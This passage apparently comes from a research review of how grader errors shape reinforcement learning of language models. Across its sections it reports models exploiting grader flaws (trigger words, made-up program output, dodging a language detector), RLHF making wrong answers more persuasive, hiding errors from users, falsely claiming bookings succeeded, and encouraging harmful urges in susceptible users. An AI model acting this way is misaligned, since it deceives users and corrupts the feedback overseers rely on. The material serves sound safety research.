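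The policy tolerated flips of whole groups well. Late in training, its average score was within 1 point of the noise-free 0.890 at flip rates up to 20%, and 2.0 points below it at 30%. The score dropped sharply at flip rates of 40% and above. These estimates are rough. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual test results, the best score was 0.854, compared with 0.891 when they flipped 10% of whole groups and 0.900 without noise. Individual flips scramble the ranking within a group, which may be why they lowered the score more at the same error rate, but they were tested in only two runs.

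Gupta and Joshi collect more results for and against the theory. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the theory predicts only slower progress at a J of 0.4. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These losses do not contradict the theory, because the models were trained for a fixed time with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The researchers had also removed the usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

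Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 even from random rewards, for which J is zero, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it can reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, whereas Llama-3.1-8B manages 3.8%. Another proposed explanation is that the limit on update size strengthens habits the model already has. Other model families gained little or got worse. This difference matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

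The sign of J predicts the direction of learning under random errors fairly well, with some unexplained exceptions. The claim that final accuracy is unaffected has much less support, and in theory it is false under a common penalty.

Plesner and colleagues also tried a grader whose errors were not random. They asked a language model to predict which tests each response would pass, instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter model as the grader, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the recorded reward kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of the good code that their own policies wrote. These results are what we would expect if the policy had learned to exploit the small grader, but they do not prove it, because there was only one run with each grader and the recorded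 and true scores came from different problems.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested that possibility by building known flaws into an otherwise perfect grader. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The experimenters could always compute the right answer, so they could track true reward, recorded reward and both error rates throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four responses to each of 64 questions per step.

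They compared random flips with rules that depended on the response. One rule rejected correct answers that used a particular LaTeX marker for setting out formulas, and another rejected correct answers that lacked it. Other rules accepted wrong answers close to the right one, or any response containing a chosen word. The table gives the percentage of 500 new questions answered correctly after training.

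| Flaw in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
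| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and rule-based false negatives mostly caused delay, in which true reward lagged behind the clean run but ended near it. OLMo with half of its right answers rejected finished 13.5 points behind the clean run, so "delay" understates the effect in that case. Accepting near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, the false-positive rate was close to 100%, so nearly every response in a group got full marks. Progress stalled because the scores differed too little for training to act on. In the selection model, J had fallen to about zero.

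Comparing the plateaus with the untrained scores of 20.6% and 16.2% makes them look better than they are. Lowering the untrained Qwen model's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes it choose likelier words, raised its score to 53.3%. Training with the "Certainly" flaw brought the model to 64.3%, only 11 points higher.

The two words had such different effects because each led the model to answer in a different way. Responses that opened with "Certainly" mostly did the arithmetic properly. When a response opened with "python", the model wrote a program and, because it couldn't run it, made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

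Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They score a batch of responses with the perfect grader, compute each response's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. The conditional advantage times the trigger's frequency equals the covariance between the trigger and true advantage. By the Price equation, this covariance measures how fast a perfect grader would make the trigger spread.

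To see how this related to the outcome, they started with 149 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses before training. They trained a separate model with each phrase as the trigger, using all 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and a random quarter of the other 119. Four of the results show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
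|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", which appears in the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct reasoning. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, and the policy learned almost as well as with a perfect grader.

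The selection model does not predict that last result, since a response containing "let me verify" always gets full marks and should survive. Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO suggests an explanation. In their model, when several correct ways of answering score equally well, GRPO favours the one that was most common at the start until it replaces the rest. If this also applies to wrong answers that always get full marks, training would replace a rare trigger with ordinary correct reasoning but could make a common trigger dominant.

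Another experiment fits the selection model better. When the grader accepted responses containing "python" only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the flaw. The grader always accepted right answers, so in both cases they were more likely to be accepted and, under the selection model, should eventually dominate.

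A low initial error rate gave little protection. Egashira and colleagues changed the rule that accepts near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it accepted either overestimates or underestimates, but not both. The new rule accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and had a lower initial false-positive rate, yet training ended worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the right answer is in the middle of a two-sided range but at the edge of a one-sided one. A model whose arithmetic is imprecise scores best by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which under the one-sided rule is no longer the right answer.

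False negatives could be extremely common without doing lasting damage. In one run, the grader rejected every answer written in English, so it initially rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but added repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Once the models could get around the rule, the false-negative rate fell quickly and their arithmetic improved.

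The asymmetry arises because a policy gains recorded reward both by avoiding false negatives and by triggering false positives. It avoids a false negative by replacing one good response with another that the grader accepts, which loses no true reward. Triggering a false positive, however, can replace a good response with a bad one. False negatives persist when the policy has no alternative that the grader accepts. For example, if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing in that subject.

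The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but it depended on what the model did before training. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so the flaw involving that word had no effect on it. However, accepting near misses made its performance collapse at most thresholds, where the other models had only plateaued. A flaw that accepted wrong answers of a certain length was hard to exploit, and the false-positive rate stayed below 30% in most of those runs.

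These were artificial flaws in a simple arithmetic task, and errors in real graders do not always grow. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of Python problems with weak tests in which the share of wrong solutions that passed did not rise over 800 training steps. They conclude from their survey that the policy's ability to find and reproduce an error matters more than the error's initial rate. They also call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO the field's largest gap.

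### Which habits spread

The Price equation applies to any habit that correlates with recorded reward, even one the grader does not check for. The grader in the "python" experiment checked only for that word, but the habit of making up a program's output spread along with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows the effect in a simple policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Each action had a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a trait that correlated with that quality to a different degree in each version of the experiment. The reward function was the same in every version, but the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

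*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework, called trait selection decomposition, meant to measure separately the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Trying to work out what the grader will reward is one such strategy, whereas a trick like writing "python" gets no reward from a grader with a different flaw.

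*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is rare at first, more diverse training can make it dominate. The diversity needed roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies it by a roughly constant factor.

This kind of reasoning, which researchers call reward-seeking, differs from exploiting a grader's errors. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model can exploit an error without knowing that a grader exists. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, for instance by solving a programming task properly because it expects a grader to catch cheating. Reward-seeking is a concern for the error rate when the grader has exploitable false positives. Egashira and colleagues found that a rare trigger often did no harm. However, this protection may depend on the policy having to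 find the trigger by chance, and a model that reasons about its grader could look for it.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training, then trained each one further on invented documents in which its grader's preferences conflicted with those of its users or developers. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right, since the models and their training differ, but they leave open how generally reinforcement learning teaches a model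 to favour its grader.

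## Measured shifts in human and model graders

In most of the training experiments described so far, researchers put the errors into the grader themselves. Other studies used people or language models as graders and measured how the graders' errors changed with the policy.

### People checking a trained model's answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that after they fixed two faults in the experiment, training made the model much more accurate. They did not repeat the tests on people, so the rise in human error measured in the original study stands, but it may not occur under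 ordinary training.

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Thirty-five people hired online judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the story in front of them. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on tests they wrote themselves. Each task had 250 questions, and no evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model they were judging.

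Training did not use these verdicts. For the story questions, the reward came from one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

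| Task and source of reward | False-positive rate | Share of all verdicts that were wrong | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. On the story questions it was close to half, and when half of the answers are right, J equals one minus twice the share of wrong verdicts. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% therefore implies a J of about −0.17, and they would have been right more often if they had reversed every verdict.

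The same pool of people judged both versions without knowing which was which, so a change in evaluators does not explain the rise in false positives. Harder questions do not explain it either, because the false-positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. After training, more of the model's wrong answers were of kinds that people find hard to catch. The earlier model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, whereas the trained model argued more consistently and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were also harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator's own tests found errors only in the earlier model's program.

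As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Chandna and colleagues found that the reward for the story questions was more flawed than the original paper had disclosed. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the replication, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

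Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a fall from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again cut the policy's stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but not all of the original result.

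The first author of the original paper told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was not given the story because human judges in earlier work had not seen all of it either. They reply that those judges had other sources of information. They did not rerun the task-specific reward model, which had the same fault, or the programming task, where the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

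The story policy usually could not find the right answer, so it could gain reward almost only by persuading. Training then improves style, as in the example of careful and persuasive answers. The human results on the story task show how far false-positive rates can rise under those conditions. The programming result is better evidence about ordinary training because most of the problems were intact, but it comes from ten evaluators. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in production systems optimised for users' feedback.

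### When the grader sees only part of the work

Wen's evaluators had the whole story but too little time to read it. In other tasks, the grader cannot see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software for someone who sees only the log. If the installation fails, the assistant can either leave the error message in the log or send it somewhere the person will not look. A log with no errors could therefore mean success or a hidden failure, and a trusting person will tend to read it as success.

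Suppose the assistant succeeds 60% of the time. A working installation is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. The person gives 0 for a visible error and 0.8 for a clean log, because they expect 80% of clean logs to come from working installations. An assistant that shows its errors receives an average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and one that hides them all receives 0.8. Hiding errors therefore adds 0.32 to the average recorded reward, while the average true reward stays at 0.6.

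This error is uneven because a hidden failure and a visible one deserve the same score but get different ones. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which the person's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. They call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises this error and so looks better than it is. In what they call overjustification, the policy accepts a lower true value to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, a policy that is best by the person's estimate, but not truly best, must do at least one of the two.

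The bias depends on the person not knowing the policy. Someone who knew that the assistant hid every error could score each clean log at 0.6, and the average would be right. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it requires exact knowledge of the policy, which keeps changing during training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. In one task, a user asked for a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry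 on as if it had not tried to book.

Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped falsely claiming success but instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This behavior was less obvious and still received false positive feedback.

### Users who are easier to please

User feedback is another source of uneven error, because some users approve of replies that others would reject. In a second task, Williams and colleagues had simulated users tell the model about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs. They made a small group of susceptible users, whom they described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rate encouragement highly, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to behave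 appropriately with everyone else.

A check of the average user would miss this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve of every harmful reply, while other users approve of none. If the model sends harmful replies to users at random, the false-positive rate is 2%. If it sends them only to susceptible users, the rate is 100%, although only the pairing of replies with users has changed. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the behaviour either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

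In another task, the model's first reply could change the simulated user who would rate its next one. Users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, then acted on the reply and rated the rest of the conversation. The simulation gave those who took the risk a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and a larger share of users went ahead as a result. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

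These experiments used simulated users, whose prompts determined which replies they would reward. The results show that a policy can find and exploit such users, but not how common such users are. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A model can still learn what works on the average annotator.

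### Mistakes in comparing two behaviours

People can also make uneven errors when they compare two behaviours instead of rating one. They may confuse two clips of a robot because the movements look alike, or because one contains a small detail that matters. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated such mistakes in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They had a program compare pairs of clips by their true reward, then reversed 10–40% of its choices according to a feature of the pair. They fitted a reward model to the resulting choices and used it to train simulated walking and running robots.

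One version reversed the choices the reward model was least certain about. At an overall error rate of 20%, random reversals give a J of 0.6 for every kind of pair. This version gives a J of −1 for the least certain fifth of pairs and 1 for the rest, which also averages 0.6.

The experiment tested RIME, a leading method for removing mistaken choices from the data. In some settings, RIME did much worse with feature-dependent errors than with random ones, and in most settings methods with no filter did better. This is probably because errors tied to a feature agree with one another and look like a real preference, whereas random errors contradict the choices around them. For the walking robot, however, errors tied to the force of its movements were easier to handle than random ones. Because Li and colleagues chose the errors themselves, the results show how uneven error affects learning, but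 not how a real person's error rate changes during training.

### A weak and a strong rubric grader

The most direct measurements during training come from language models that grade with rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They compared the grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

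On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of both. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited the answer in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

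| Grader | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of new credits that are wrong differs from a false-positive rate because it can rise even if the grader makes mistakes no more often than before. Suppose a policy newly meets 30 criteria between two checks, and the grader wrongly credits 10 others. A quarter of the new credits are wrong. If the policy then improves more slowly and newly meets only 5 criteria by the next check, another 10 mistakes would make up two thirds of the new credits.

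Under constant-rate error, the recorded reward rises only when the true reward does. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, however, the reward based on the panel's verdicts levelled off while the recorded reward kept climbing, so the signed bias was growing. GPT-4o-mini itself did not change during training, so the mix of answers probably shifted toward the kind it overrates.

The grader tended to wrongly credit answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied what the criterion required them to state, or addressed the right topic but lacked the specific point. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many wrong credits, but in nearly the same proportions. The mix of errors also stayed much the same throughout training, so the policy seems to have produced more of the existing kinds instead of discovering new ones.

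On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under GPT-4o-mini on medical questions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the panel is made up of language models, which may share some of the grader's errors.

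Using a more accurate grader did not correct the rubrics' flaws. In the medical run graded by GPT-OSS-120B, the panel models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors. GPT-OSS-120B was mostly right by the rubric, but if the designer's standard is overall quality, even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly makes action-dependent errors, because it overrates long answers that cover every listed point.

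### How soon a policy exploits an error

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a policy takes to exploit a rubric grader's bias. They added a known bias to the grader so they could tell when the policy exploited it. One language model scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The feature was a set of words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular layout. They tried each feature on two datasets, one on following instructions and one on health, for eight runs with Qwen3-4B.

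The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues date the start to the step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. In the other two runs, the policy had not exploited the bonus by the end of training, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature.

Exploitation began earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers at the start of training. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, where a value above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. In the instruction-following runs, exploitation began at step 116 for the chosen words (odds ratio 1.09), step 301 for the layout (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). The health runs followed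 the same pattern. This fits the Price equation, under which a feature spreads faster if answers that have it already score well for other reasons, though six runs are too few to settle the point.

Once exploitation began, the feature usually became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the layout only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Exploitation that began late could still do a lot of damage. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, down from 31.7 before training. Training without a bonus raised the score to 33.3.

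The bonus was a fixed error that affected some answers more than others, and training changed the mix of answers. The same happens with errors that nobody added on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run by Zhao and colleagues in which the language-model grader tended to accept certain stock opening phrases. The policy collapsed until almost all its outputs were one such phrase with no answer after it.

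Gupta and Joshi also describe a case in which the grader changed. In a run by B. He and colleagues, the policy answered each question several times, and its most common answer served as the answer key, so each update to the policy also changed the grader. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the recorded reward kept rising.

### Weak tests whose errors did not spread

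The best counter-evidence comes from ordinary software tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on 250 Python problems from MBPP, a standard set with about three tests per problem. These tests accept some wrong programs. In parallel runs, Zhang trained the same models on the same problems but graded their programs with a different set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance.

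In the first experiment, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, 14.5% of the programs accepted in the first quarter of training passed the original tests but failed the larger set. In the last quarter the share was 15.2%, a difference within the range of chance. Two other models showed no rise over 400 steps, so Zhang retrained them from the start for 800. In both models, the share of groups in which every accepted program was wrong, and which therefore rewarded only wrong programs, changed by about −0.01 percentage points per 100 steps.

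This evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B than for Llama-3.2-1B. For DeepSeek, the experiment could reliably detect a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. For Llama, it would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time. Zhang also inspected the 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed that only about 48% were wrong programs. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the larger set of tests.

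The weak original tests inflated the recorded reward without measurably harming performance. Qwen runs with these tests earned 8.37 points more reward than runs with the larger test set, but scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems. According to Zhang's analysis, a loss of more than 0.75 points is unlikely.

The selection model predicts that wrong programs will remain a constant share of those accepted. A fixed set of tests always gives the same program the same verdict, so training reinforces all passing programs equally, and the ratio of right to wrong among them stays the same on each problem. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, can still rise as training removes the programs that fail. If right programs grow from 37% to 43% of all attempts while wrong ones remain 15% of those accepted, the false-positive rate rises from about 10% to about 13%. Zhang's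 results show that accepted wrong programs did not become more common relative to right ones, but not that the false-positive rate stayed constant.

Weak tests also differ from the rubric graders in what a policy can learn from them. Each gap in the tests lets through particular wrong programs on a particular problem, whereas adding more points to an answer can win credit from a lenient rubric grader on almost any question. Zhang found no sign that the policy had learned a habit that triggers the tests' uneven errors across problems. In the largest group of confirmed false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size and runs of this length, and a more capable policy might find such a habit.

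### Comparisons between fixed models

A grader's error rate can also depend on which model's answers it is grading, even when none of the models is being trained against it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then graded its own answers and the others' without an answer key. For each problem, the graders were given four right and four wrong answers from each model where possible.

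Graders caught fewer of a model's wrong answers the stronger the model was, while their sensitivity rose only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite this fall in specificity, from 0.68 to 0.17. At a specificity of 0.17, J could not exceed 0.17 even if the grader recognised every right answer.

Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relation between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that graders caught. This counts against the explanation that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot because they occur on harder problems. Difficulty did matter for right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, the grader rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

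Training may change the mix in the same way, by making a policy more capable and its mistakes subtler. Or it may favour whatever a particular grader accepts, which the comparison cannot capture. For graders with an answer key, Gupta and Joshi treat a loss of accuracy during training as a hypothesis. But the comparison shows the risk of applying one model's error rates to another. A developer who measured a specificity of 0.68 on a weak model's answers and assumed it held for a strong model could be wrong by 51 points.

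## Correcting feedback with a measured error rate

A developer who has measured a grader's error rates can use them to correct its scores. Epidemiologists have long corrected recorded disease rates this way, and researchers have adapted their formula to correct training rewards. The correction works well when the error rates are the same for every action. When they vary with the action and the grader scores a worse action above a better one, the usual version keeps that wrong ranking and makes the gap between the two scores look larger.

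### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The recorded success rate is q = FP + Jp. Solving for the true rate, p, gives the correction that Crayton tried:

p = (q − FP) / J

Because FP is one minus specificity, the numerator is the recorded rate plus specificity minus one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models that judge other models' answers.

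In their example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so the recorded rate is 0.3 + 0.6p, where p is the true rate. A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The recorded rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.6 recovers the true rate in both cases.

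A developer has to estimate the two error rates from gold labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader scores n responses, and people also label m₀ bad responses and m₁ good ones. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FP(1 − FP)/m₀ + p² × FN(1 − FN)/m₁] / J²

Automatic grading is cheap, so the developer can make n large enough to make the first term negligible. The other two terms depend on the number of gold labels. With Lee and colleagues' judge, a true rate of 50% and 100 labels of each type, the 95% interval extends about 9 percentage points either side of the estimate. On a hard task where only 10% of responses are good, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. The best split is then about 14 bad responses for every good one, although the developer can't always tell in advance which responses are bad. Lee and colleagues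 suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each type to guide the split.

Halving J quadruples the variance if the numerator stays the same, because the numerator is divided by J². Greiner showed in 2003 that the corrected rate can have a larger typical error than the uncorrected one. The same happened in Nab and colleagues' simulated iron trials when the measurements were weak.

### The same correction applied to rewards

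Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two versions for training. The backward correction changes the reward for each response:

- an accepted response gets (1 − FP)/J
- a rejected response gets −FP/J

With these values, good responses average exactly 1 and bad ones exactly 0. For the language-model grader, which has a false-positive rate of 33.6%, a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a J of 0.502, an accepted response gets 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. The grader accepts a good response 83.8% of the time, so a good response averages 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67, which is 1. A bad response averages 0.336 × 1.32 − 0.664 × 0.67, which is 0.

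The idea is older than language-model training. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, estimated how often each true reward turned into each recorded one, and used those rates to construct unbiased rewards. On five Atari games, their method raised a standard algorithm's average score by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at 30%.

The backward correction needs both error rates, and its rewards become very large when J is small. Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It is meant to make the average update point in the same direction as a perfect grader's, but not to restore its length. Weighting accepted responses by FN and rejected ones by FN − 1 would do this. Good responses then average 0 and bad ones average −J, a difference of J, and the weights don't require dividing by a small number.

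GRPO can cancel either correction because it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any constant added to every score and any positive factor multiplying every score. In the earlier group with three accepted responses out of eight, replacing the scores of 1 and 0 with 1.32 and −0.67 leaves the advantages at +1.29 and −0.77.

According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers therefore apply the corrections after this normalisation. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by changing the divisor. They correct the rewards, subtract the group's average, and then divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. Most of their experiments use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

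### Gains in training experiments

Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with false negatives that depended on the format of the answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, it scored 31.2, versus 20.4 without correction. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. With real graders instead of artificial errors, the gain over the uncorrected rule was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

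El Mansouri and colleagues first randomly flipped correct verdicts at known rates. They trained five small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics with Dr. GRPO, and the corrected run did better in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. They then used existing reward models as graders and estimated the error rates from labelled data.

| Policy | Reward model | FP | FN | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
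|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
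| Llama-3.2-1B, code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

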